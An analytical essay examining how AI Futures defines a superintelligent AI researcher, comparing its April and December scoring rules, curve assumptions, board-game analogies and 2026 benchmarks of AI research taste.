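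The December rule uses only the employees' ranking. It places the top employee 3.2 SDs above the median employee, as it would in any group of 1,000, and the SIAR 9.7 SDs above. Someone that rare among employees is ten times rarer among applicants, which puts the SIAR about 10 SDs above the median applicant and 6.1 above the top researcher. If each SD multiplies a researcher's value by 1.5, the SIAR must be worth about 12 top researchers, twice as many as under the April rule. The figure is higher because the company hired from a narrow part of the applicants' curve, and the December method spreads those employees over a whole bell curve.

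Kokotajlo and Lifland left out the hiring cutoff, which makes little difference under the April rule. Under the December rule, the cutoff could double the target, at least in this example. The second survey, with twelve answers, is too small to show how much the cutoff matters in practice. Hiring like this would raise the ratio in that survey from 1 to between 1.04 and 1.14, depending on whether one compares the factors or their logarithms, and so few answers can't reveal a change of that size.

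The hiring cutoff also affects comparisons with the wider field. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the median machine-learning professional is a bit better than the worst researcher at a leading company, as long as the worst is as far below the company's median as the best is above it. They added that the cutoff may make this untrue. If the company turns away everyone far below its median, its worst researcher could be well ahead of the typical professional. The field-wide gap, which the April forecast uses for ASI, would then be larger than they supposed.

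One possible fix is a standardised reference population, which AI Futures adopted for ASI but not for SIAR. More simply, forecasters could publish a headcount, a date and a top-to-median ratio with each forecast. Two forecasters with different SIAR dates could then tell whether they disagree about AI or only about the size of a company.

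## Whether the human scale continues above the best human

A survey can at best measure the distance from a company's median researcher to its top one. The two-gap rule extends the scale above the top researcher by twice that distance, into a range with no human researchers to ask about. An AI can be assigned a position in that range, but how much better its research would be is an open question.

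### The nine-SD objection

Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simpler forecasting model, also summarised the December model on the online forum LessWrong, apparently in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum's copy of the December post. The commenter wrote that he had "no idea" whether someone 9 SDs above the human median could find research ideas 50 times better.

The figure of 50 is based on the assumption that each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5 above the human range as well as inside it. The model also assumes that an AI moves up the human scale by the same number of SDs with each doubling of its effective compute.

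One of the model's builders replied that the summary had left out the limits on taste. These limits make taste in the model grow more slowly than an exponential, though an exponential is a good approximation around the human range.

A simple formula shows what such a limit does. Let u be the taste an AI would have without a limit, measured in top researchers, and let K be the most taste that any mind could have:

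taste with a limit = u × K ÷ (K − 1 + u)

The top researcher still scores 1, and taste never exceeds K, however large u becomes. Without a limit, a SIAR has 13.7 times the top researcher's taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the limit is at least 1,000 times the best humans' taste. A SIAR has 13.5 times the top researcher's taste with K at 1,000, 12.1 times with K at 100, and 6 times with K at 10.

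AI Futures may use a different formula, but any limit as high as 1,000 would hardly affect an AI at 9 SDs. The reply doesn't settle the objection, because the model still gives such an AI about 50 times the median researcher's taste unless the limit is much lower than its builders seem to think. AI Futures also say that the limits usually make little difference to how long the model takes to reach ASI.

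A calculation in a footnote to the December post suggests that, with Lifland's median settings, taste rises by about a quarter of a doubling (0.248) for each doubling of effective compute. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then multiplies taste by about 1.8. The SDs cancel out in this calculation, so the objection doesn't depend on imagining a person at 9 SDs. Kwa's question becomes whether the factor of 1.8 still applies when the AI is already better than every human.

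Forecasters disagree widely about the limits. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, GATE, an Epoch AI model of automation, by default caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level, while Davidson's 2023 model allows a trillion times. At the same factor of 1.8 per OOM, software improvements could multiply taste by about 10 under the first limit and about 950 under the second. If an AI had already matched the top researcher in 2025, better software alone would not have made it a SIAR under GATE's limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider that limit far too low.

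### Three curves through the same two points

The forecasters estimate two points on the human curve. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. Many curves pass through both points, and the table compares three of them.

On the lognormal curve, each SD multiplies taste by a constant factor. On the power law, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies taste by a constant factor, here about 1.6. On the bounded curve, no human can have more than 4 times the median researcher's taste. The limit of 4 is only an example, since two points aren't enough to locate a limit.

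| Rarity among researchers | Lognormal | Power law | Bounded at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (median) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 (top researcher) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 in a million | 7.5 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 1 in a billion | 12.7 | 68 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1.4 × 10^20 (SIAR) | 51 | 15,000 | 4.0 |

A human as rare as a SIAR would match about 14 top researchers on the lognormal curve, about 4,000 on the power law, and 1.08 on the bounded curve. Under the December definition, the choice of curve therefore changes what a SIAR can do by a factor of several thousand, while the April target is 13.7 top researchers on every curve.

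The three curves already differ at the 1-in-10 level, where the twelve survey answers are closest to the lognormal. This is some evidence that the other two do not describe the whole range. But skill could follow a lognormal curve up to the top researcher and flatten just above, and a survey of colleagues could not detect that.

A bounded curve also creates a problem for the December rule. Suppose the best possible human has 4 times the median researcher's taste and an AI has 4.01 times. The AI outranks everyone in the imaginary population, however many parallel Earths it includes, so it is at the 100th percentile. No finite number of SDs corresponds to that percentile, so the AI passes the test for two gaps or any other number. It would count as a SIAR despite being only 8% better than the company's top researcher. The model avoids this case by assuming a human curve with no upper end.

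Readers of Astral Codex Ten have argued about a similar problem with running speed. One objected to working out standard deviations (SDs) backwards from a person's rank, and instead treated an SD as a fixed 1 metre per second, so that a runner 10 SDs above average would run at 15 metres per second. Another replied that one could just as well invent a "Speed Quotient" that works like IQ, with an average of 100 and 15 points per SD, on which Usain Bolt would score about 195.

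A car can be placed on a scale of human running speed if the scale uses a fixed unit, such as miles per hour. If the scale instead ranks runners by how rare their speed is, a car has a place on it only if some human, however rare, could run that fast. AI Futures uses a ranking, so its SDs above the best human are meaningful only if a human could in principle be that good.

### Testing the many-Earths remark

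Kokotajlo and Lifland's remark about parallel Earths can be used to check which curve they have in mind. They expected the best person from a thousand or a million Earths to have perhaps 10 times the taste of today's best human. The lognormal curve gives only 2 to 3.4 times for a thousand or a million copies of a 1,000-person company.

The forecasters may have meant the best researcher in the world rather than in one company. Redwood Research counts 2 million people in the field, and the forecasters put the ratio of its top researcher to its median at 10 to 33. If ability follows a lognormal curve with those values, the best person from a million Earths would be 3 to 5 times as good as today's best. Even with a ratio of 33, finding someone 10 times as good would take about two billion Earths.

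The power law in the table fits the remark much better. A thousand copies of the company would produce someone with 4.3 times the top researcher's taste, and a million copies someone with 18 times. About 56,000 copies would reach 10 times, which is between the two numbers of Earths in the remark.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the distribution of human research taste as "heavy-tailed", which fits both curves, but the two lead to very different forecasts. If the intuition about Earths is right, the lognormal curve badly understates how good very rare people are, and the December definition requires an AI worth thousands of top researchers. If the lognormal is right, the best researcher from a million Earths would be about three times as good as today's best, which is well short of a SIAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland can't rely on both, and the lognormal has at least some survey evidence behind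 it, while the remark about Earths is only a guess.

### How fast AI has crossed the human range

AI's progress in other skills might show what happens when it reaches the top of the human range. AI Futures has already used past cases of AI crossing the human range to set the rate at which an AI's taste improves.

Going from the median researcher's taste to 3.7 times as much takes about 1.9 doublings of taste. At the pace they settled on, 0.248 doublings of taste for each doubling of effective compute, that requires about 7.6 doublings of effective compute, a roughly 200-fold increase, or 2.3 OOMs. At Davidson and Houlden's estimate of one OOM a year, an AI would go from the median to the top human researcher in a little over two years. The two further gaps to SIAR would take another four to five years if progress didn't speed up.

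Greenblatt's ranking method also gives 2.3 OOMs. Both estimates assume that progress in other skills carries over to research, so they may be wrong for the same reason.

Weak evidence on research itself suggests a similar crossing time. Another commenter on the forum post cited studies that compared research ideas from language models and people, or tested how well models predict AI research results. The commenter concluded that models then about a year old were roughly as good as a PhD student at a top institution, if not better. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was near the level of a top researcher on the TasteVal tasks, if the forecasters are right about the size of the human gap. The crossing took about two years if a strong PhD student is about as good as a leading company's median researcher, but that is a big assumption, and the tests in those studies were quite different from TasteVal.

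Data of this kind covers only progress within the human range, and the model assumes the same pace above it. This assumption matters more than the cap because, according to the forum summary, the time from automated coder to ASI is very sensitive to how fast taste improves with effective compute.

### Chess, Go and draughts

AI has been better than the best humans at some board games for years, but the time it took to cross the same part of the human range differed greatly between games. In chess, the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament in 1988, and its successor Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match nine years later, in 1997. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, five months later.

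In both Go and chess, programs kept improving after they surpassed the best humans. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog wrote that chess programs have kept improving at the same rate over the last decade, long after surpassing humans. The reader expects progress to slow eventually, when programmers run out of easy improvements, because any finite system has a limit.

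The two-gap rule can be applied to chess, where Elo ratings form a log scale. A player rated 400 points above another should score ten points for every one the weaker player scores, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. If the median professional is a grandmaster rated 2,500 and the best is a world champion rated about 2,850, the gap is about 350 points, so a program two gaps above the champion would need a rating of about 3,550.

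The reader mentioned programs rated 3,300 and 3,700, which are 1.3 and 2.4 gaps above the champion. If program and human ratings are comparable, the stronger program is the chess equivalent of a SIAR and should score more than 130 points for each point the champion scores. The comparison is rough because programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other.

This result depends heavily on who counts as the median. If the median player is a club player rated 1,600, the gap is 1,250 points and a chess SIAR would need a rating of 5,350, far above either program's rating.

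In draughts, by contrast, the best human player, Marion Tinsley, lost only a handful of games in about forty years. In 2007 a team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A perfect program can therefore do little better against strong opponents than Tinsley did.

Tinsley's case also weakens Scott Alexander's argument that when a champion stands out from everyone else, as Usain Bolt does, better performance is probably possible. Tinsley stood out from his rivals even though he was close to the limit.

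Progress can also stop well above the human level. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record. Three or four generations of aircraft technology each improved, reached their limits and gave way to the next. The last, the ramjet, reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood since because there wasn't the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. Nobody could have predicted that speed from the progress of propeller planes alone.

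### How far research resembles a game

AI could improve past the best human more slowly in research than in board games. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won. A research AI has to wait for experiments that use scarce chips, and often can't tell for months whether an idea mattered. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such obstacles to take years rather than decades to overcome. As an example, they cite the progress from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a program that learned to play video games from far less practice.

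The value of research also has no obvious equivalent of a draw. A chess program can't do better than win, and a draughts player can't force a win against perfect play, but one research idea can be worth a hundred times as much as another. Research might therefore leave more room for improvement at the top than games do.

A third difference is how people measure the lead. A program that outscores the champion 130 to 1 might still choose the same move in most positions. Its advantage comes from the few moves where they differ, and the opponent's mistakes turn that small advantage into a nearly certain win. Research has no opponent whose mistakes would magnify a small advantage. If an AI chose the same experiment as the top researcher nine times out of ten, it would learn about the same from those nine, so its lead would have to come from the tenth.

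Games are therefore good evidence that the best human is often well below the limit, but we can infer little from them about how much more an AI would learn from each experiment.

### What better choices can yield

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue for a large range above humans mainly because they see no sharp diminishing returns at the top of the human range. They add that an AI designer could avoid the human brain's known inefficiencies. The Lindy analogy also supports a large range, but less strongly.

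The forecasters also suggest that the ratio of AI to human research speed may become meaningless while it is still growing. Humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could have, and a very capable AI might make discoveries that humans never could. In those fields, the AI would be infinitely faster than unaided humans. The forecasters weren't sure how to handle this, and suggested reading their largest progress multipliers as a kind of average over fields with finite and infinite ratios. If they are right, a milestone defined by a ratio works only for research that humans could eventually do themselves.

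The best argument against the scale continuing is that top researchers' experiments may already succeed too often to leave enough room for improvement. Suppose 30% of the top researcher's experiments teach the company something useful, as in Epoch AI's example of a superstar who learns from three large experiments out of ten. An AI with perfect judgement would succeed every time, which is only 3.3 times as often. For an AI to be 13.7 times as good just by picking successful experiments, the top researcher would have to succeed no more than about 7% of the time. The median researcher would then succeed about 2% of the time.

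Some of those failures are probably bad luck. If even a perfect judge could foresee no more than half of the successes, the AI would succeed at most 50% of the time, and its advantage over a researcher who succeeds 30% of the time would shrink to at most 1.7 times.

This limit applies only to picking winners from a given set of ideas. Research taste also includes thinking of better ideas and learning more from each result. In the 30% example, an AI whose experiments always worked would still reach 13.7 times if each success were worth about four times as much as the top researcher's. According to the forum summary, a superhuman researcher might also learn to run experiments with less computing power, and so run more of them on the same chips. A SIAR is possible on these numbers, but it would need both better ideas than the best human's and better judgement about which will work.

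Kaj Sotala is more optimistic about prediction in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, which examines how AI could improve on human experts. He finds that prediction has real limits, but that they don't seem to restrict what AI can do by much. Experts rely on mental simulation and pattern recognition, and he thinks AI could become substantially better at both. However, his conclusion is about thinking in general, and choosing experiments is harder to improve by thought alone. Another commenter on the forum post suspected that extra thinking about an experiment quickly stops helping until new results arrive.

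Harder problems could also shrink the gap between good and bad judgement. The December model already assumes that each software improvement takes more effort than the last, but it treats this difficulty as separate from taste, so better taste is always worth the same factor. If later ideas are also harder to judge in advance, good researchers will have only a slight advantage over average ones in choosing them, and a SIAR's advantage will shrink as the easy ideas run out. The gap could instead grow, since beginners may do almost as well as experts on easy problems and fail completely on hard ones.

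Computing power and time also set limits that better taste can't remove. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on doing work in parallel could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research and supplies millions of virtual researchers. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. An AI with excellent taste would need fewer experiments, but it would still have to wait for any result that its next choice depends on.

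Research skill can probably go somewhat beyond the best human's, because experiments often fail and because AI went far past the best players in chess and Go. The evidence for a factor of 14 is much weaker, because the lognormal curve was fitted to people and the estimate of how fast AI improves comes from progress within the human range.

Tests of taste could soon provide better evidence, since the best AIs are already near the top of the range that Jaffe and Sherburn can measure. If the December model is right, an AI with ten times the effective compute of Claude Opus 5.5 should get about 1.8 times as much from each unit of computing power, and one with a hundred times the effective compute should get about 3 times as much. The uncertainty in *TasteVal*'s figure for Opus 5.5 is too wide for evaluators to detect the 1.8-fold difference reliably, so they would need more tasks or a larger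 jump in effective compute.

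## What the definition leaves out

An AI's position on the human scale is a single number, but research takes several skills, and an AI can be far better than people at some and worse at others.

### One number for several skills

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland measured skill by the value of an AI's labour, so a great strength can make up for a serious weakness. By their survey's figures, a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) must be worth 39 top researchers. If the effects of taste and other skills multiply, an AI with only the median researcher's taste, 3.25 times lower than the top researcher's, could qualify by being about 127 times as good as the top researcher at everything else, which is mainly engineering. Yet the forecasters estimate that coding 100 times faster makes research only about 5 times faster.

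AI Futures closed most of this loophole in December by setting separate requirements for coding and taste. But taste also covers several skills. In his AXRP interview, Lifland said they include setting the overall direction of research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that AIs with different abilities might pursue different research agendas, but recommended reducing such differences to one dimension for simplicity. They also argued that weakness in one skill need not hold research back. Suppose an AI is vastly better than people at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out, and that carrying them out takes half of researchers' time. Even with no speed-up in that half, they wrote, much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress.

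That is a good answer when the weak skill only slows the work down. But weak judgement can make the whole result worthless, and then being fast or numerous doesn't help.

### Good engineering, rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested judgement and engineering together. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. One question was about the "personas" that language models take on and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for AI use and rented chips.

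The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers still gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own early ones. The agents went wrong after those ideas failed. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent gave up all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Reviewer Viet Nguyen compared this reasoning to proof by example.

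Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent, so more resources would probably not have helped. AI reviewers read the drafts over fifteen rounds and raised many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of fixing the faults. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent used up its budget in just over two days and failed in much the same ways.

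Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Stronger models have also come out since. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is this open-ended, since much of it may be improving a fixed score.

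Even so, the result is very different from Opus 5.5's success in *TasteVal*, the test by Jaffe and Sherburn. The newer model surely explains part of the difference, but the agents in the unpublished projects failed mainly at decisions that Jaffe and Sherburn made in advance for *TasteVal*, such as what evidence would answer the question.

### Proposing, predicting and choosing

Other tests from 2026 break judgement into smaller parts. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, forecast whether each would pass a threshold, and ranked them. Other AIs then tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

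The models were good at proposing experiments but less good at choosing among them. The judges rated 194 of the proposals sound, valuable and new. The models' first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the first experiment the model had written down.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way, but the AI reviewers more often recommended a larger study for the proposals of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Which pair has better taste depends on how much weight originality is given.

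In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found that models were bad at predicting which of two AI-written research proposals experienced AI safety researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right for 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferences 77% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the best models at general computer work. There were only 92 pairs, so each model's score could be off by about 10 points. A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

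In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models, mostly smaller ones, the literature up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. They measured how much the proposals overlapped with human papers published in 2026, and compared this with the overlap among those papers. The proposals' overlap was 26% as high for cited sources and 18% as high for ideas. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers but rarely took the same approach. On a 100-point scale, reviewers who didn't know which documents came from AIs scored the proposals 20 points lower than the papers on expected success, but only 4 points lower on presentation.

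Overlap with human papers is a doubtful measure of taste, because Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from reviewers. The ratings are better evidence of taste, but they cover only 192 documents.

Combining these results into one number would require deciding how much each part counts. Suppose the parts multiply, and an AI is 13.7 times as good as the top researcher at running a series of experiments but only a third as good at choosing the problem. It would then be about 4.6 times as good overall, well short of a SIAR.

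### Copies with the same blind spots

A company's researchers have different blind spots, so one often catches what another misses. Copies of one AI are likely to miss the same things. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a staff of copies of the best researcher would be worse than a varied staff of equally good researchers. Their requirement that a SAR be broad doesn't solve this, since an AI could know every speciality and still make the same mistake in all of them.

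They allowed for this in their forecast with a factor that reduces the speed of research. They guessed a factor between 0.8 and 1 for a superhuman coder. For a SAR, their text gives 0.28 to 0.95, which they call a wild guess, but their table gives 0.25 to 0.95 and a separate calculation uses 0.3 to 1.

Without this factor, the SAR's progress multiplier in their main calculation would be about 52 instead of 26. With the factor at either end of the range in their text, the multiplier would be about 15 or 50.

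They didn't halve their other estimate, 24, as they did in the main calculation, although that estimate is based on copies of a whole, varied staff and SARs would all be alike. Halving it would give about 12, so the two estimates agree closely partly because of this omission. The SIAR's multiplier is ten times the SAR's, so it has the same problem.

A company could try to get more variety by using different AIs, but they may also produce similar ideas. One of Kanke's papers described a faster way for language models to produce text and included an argument that the method was correct. The four larger models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, worked on it both alone and in teams. In all eight attempts, the same check of that argument came first. Teams of several instances of one model cost about $24 for each set of five experiments, compared with $15 for a single instance, and their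 proposals weren't measurably better.

More copies don't help much either. When Zhong and colleagues had models write up to 17 times as many proposals, the overlap with human papers rose only slightly and then levelled off.

Instructions can make a model's proposals more varied, but getting them to cover the good ideas seems harder. On a measure of how little each proposal has in common with its nearest neighbours, the model K2 Horizon scored 49% on machine learning systems without guidance. When Zhong and colleagues assigned topics and let the agents see each other's work, it scored 85%, almost exactly the same as the human papers. Its ideas still matched about as few of the human ones as before.

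Current tests may also miss blind spots that all the AIs share. Two of Kanke's three auditors were among the models that proposed the experiments, and the third was also a language model. Comparing the auditors' verdicts with those of human experts would show whether the auditors overlook the same things as the proposers.

### Who sets the direction

The December model reportedly averages taste over a company's researchers, with AIs replacing any humans they surpass. How much an AI appears to help depends on this use of an average. The table compares the plain average with the opposite extreme, in which the top researcher chooses the direction and only their taste matters. It uses a top-to-median ratio of 3.7 and a lognormal curve.

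| AI's taste | Improvement in the company's taste, plain average | Improvement if the best researcher sets the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | 1.1 times | None |
| 90th percentile | 1.6 times | None |
| Top researcher | 3.4 times | None |
| SIAR | 46 times | 13.7 times |

A real company is somewhere between the two. Using the average makes AIs look useful too early and overstates the advantage of a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) over a human staff by up to a factor of three. It doesn't change the SIAR threshold, which compares one AI with one researcher.

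People still seem to set the direction of research. Kanke cites a risk assessment in which METR looked at AI agents inside four leading companies and found no evidence that any company relied on the agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

One of the model's builders also acknowledged that the model doesn't really represent how human and AI taste might complement each other. The unpublished projects may be an example. The AI reviewers listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The human experts knew which faults were fatal. A researcher who spent an hour on that list early in the project might have sent the agent in a better direction.

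Neither version of the definition covers the case where a human and a SIAR together do better research than the SIAR alone. A SIAR has to be better than any human working alone, but working with a human might still improve its results, especially if its abilities are uneven. Lifland told AXRP that people would still be useful after AI could fully replace a company's coders, and the same may be true of research.

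### Taste that goes out of date

One objection is that research taste is a set of hunches that go out of date. The objection applies to the use of the gap between median and top human researchers as a measure, as well as to the forecasts. An AI could catch up once by reading every textbook, but its hunches would then start to go out of date.

Faster progress would make the AI's hunches go out of date sooner. Suppose they lose half their value over four years of progress at the ordinary human pace. At a progress multiplier of 25, that would take about two months, and at 250 about six days. With the same chips, the company would run far fewer experiments for each year's worth of progress, so the AI would have less to learn from before the field moved on. The AI could keep its taste only by learning more from each experiment.

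The human gap could change too. Suppose AI companies switch to methods nobody has much experience with, and the top researcher's taste falls from 3.7 times the median researcher's to twice. Under the April rule, a SIAR would then need to be worth only 4 top researchers, down from 13.7. AI Futures partly avoids this by imagining a SAR working at a present-day company, but that judges the AI on a kind of research it may no longer do.

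There is little evidence on how quickly taste becomes outdated. In Zhong and colleagues' test, the two models trained before 2026 matched human ideas better than the four newer ones, reaching 26% of the human level compared with 14% for the newer models. This gives no sign that older knowledge hurts, but Llama 4 Scout's poor ratings suggest that a high match may mean little. Kanke's results are slightly better evidence. The models' forecasts beat a simple base rate even though the papers were only weeks or months old. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the planned experiments, forecast about as accurately as one that had also searched the literature. Some judgement therefore carries over to new work, at least when it is similar to the old. Neither test covers a change as large as the one from image classifiers to chatbots.

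### Discoveries no human could make

Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that the progress multiplier has no clear meaning for discoveries that people could never make. Their scenario still shows it reaching 1,000,000 by 2035, and they suggest reading that figure as a mixture of fields where AI is 1,000 times as fast and fields where it is infinitely fast.

An ordinary average of those speeds would be infinite. Averaging the time each field takes gives a finite answer, but it would be 1,000,000 only if 99.9% of the research were beyond humans. Someone would also have to decide how much each field counts. Those weights can't be based on human research time, because no amount of it would be enough in the fields that people can't master.

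The problem could arise well before 2035. The estimate of 19 human-only years from SAR to SIAR assumes that people could eventually build a SIAR without AI help. If people could never take one of the necessary steps, the number of years is infinite, even if SARs could take that step in a month. The distance from SAR to SIAR on the scale would be the same, but the forecasters could no longer convert it into a date.

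The April version also can't measure a SIAR that makes discoveries top researchers never would, since no number of them could match it. December's imaginary population works a little better. A one-in-10^20 person might have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would have, so the AI can still be ranked by that person's rarity. This fails only for an AI better than any possible human. Comparing the AI with a large group of experts requires no ratio, because the AI only has to outperform the group.

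### No test for an AI above the top researcher

Both versions set the AI's speed, number of copies and share of computing power as conditions, so forecasters don't have to estimate them. Evaluators could check these fairly easily for a real system. They would still need to measure its skill, and neither version includes a test that can measure skill above the top researcher's level.

Tests that use human opinion as the answer key can't measure judgement better than any human researcher's, because an AI with such judgement would lose marks wherever the researchers were wrong. Researchers in the *TASTE* study agreed with one another only 53% of the time at first. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their differences and Baig and colleagues kept only the confident answers, and to 77% after the close calls were also dropped. Comparing an AI's ideas with published papers has the same problem.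 *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt, used how quickly papers gather citations, which it describes as a possibly flawed stand-in for taste.

Expert review can show that a paper is bad, as it did for the two unpublished questions. But the top score is 6 out of 6, and papers by a SAR and a SIAR might both receive it.

Measuring results is more promising. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks where the best possible score is far beyond what experts reach. They measure taste by the chip time needed to match a score, so an AI gets no credit for beating the expert's final score. To get around this, they compare newer models with an AI, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result into human units. This could work well above the human range, although each conversion adds error.

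The result also depends heavily on how taste is measured. By chip time, the best models' taste has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. By final score, it has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. If Opus 5.5 is level with the top researcher and a SIAR needs 13.7 times as much taste, a SIAR would arrive in a little under a year on the first trend and in about four and a half years on the second. The chip-time measure is closer to AI Futures' idea of taste.

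Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures model. With this change, the chance that better taste alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that taste in choosing problems improves as fast as taste in running experiments.

Forecasters seem to care most about longer and more open-ended projects. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 people with outstanding forecasting records how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the other group. Those medians rose to 20.5% and 18% when the groups imagined that AI had beaten human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Both groups thought that beating people on day-long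 tasks would tell them little, partly because many already expected it. The sample was small, but the results suggest that a convincing test would need to last weeks.

To test the two-gap rule, evaluators would have to give the same month-long projects to enough of one company's researchers to find both the median and the top, and then to an AI limited to the allowed share of computing power. Based on Epoch AI's rough pay estimates, 20 typical researchers would cost about $1.7 million for the month and one superstar at least $2.5 million, not including the cost of chips.
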